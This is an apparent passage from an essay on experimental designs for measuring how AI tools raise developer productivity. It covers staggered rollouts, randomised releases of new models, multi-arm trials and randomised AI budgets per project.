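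A company about to introduce a new tool can avoid much of this reluctance through a *staggered rollout*, in which people get access at different times. Developers at He and colleagues' company chose when to start, so those who started early differed from the rest. If a company instead randomly divided 800 developers into four groups and gave one more group access each month, everybody would have the tool by the start of the fourth month. Until then, the company could compare developers who had it with similar developers still waiting. But it couldn't measure long-term effects this way. He and colleagues found that output rose by only about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising for months as they used it more.

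Once everybody uses AI, a company can randomise the release of each new model. A randomly chosen half of its staff gets the new model, while the other half keeps the old one for a few more weeks. Nobody has to work without AI, and the company learns how much the new model adds. If five successive models each raised output by 8%, the total gain would be 1.08^5, or about 1.47-fold. But the errors would accumulate too. If each estimate had a standard error of three percentage points, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold. The result would also leave out any gains that people make only after months of practice.

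A longer trial can include new models without averaging their results together, which Hong and colleagues had to do. Whenever a model comes out, the researchers open a new group for it and randomly assign some of the next participants to that group. They should compare these people only with others who joined the trial at the same time, since later participants may already know more about AI. The researchers could publish results for each model as soon as enough people had finished, but they would need a steady supply of participants.

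Laboratories could also randomise how much AI labour each project gets. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The records aren't enough to tell how much of that increase came from the extra spending, because developers chose how much to use and the models improved at the same time. A laboratory could instead give some randomly chosen projects ten times the usual budget for AI agents and compare their results with the others' after a few weeks. It would have to repeat the trial when the next model came out, but that would be fairly easy because nobody would have to give up AI to take part.
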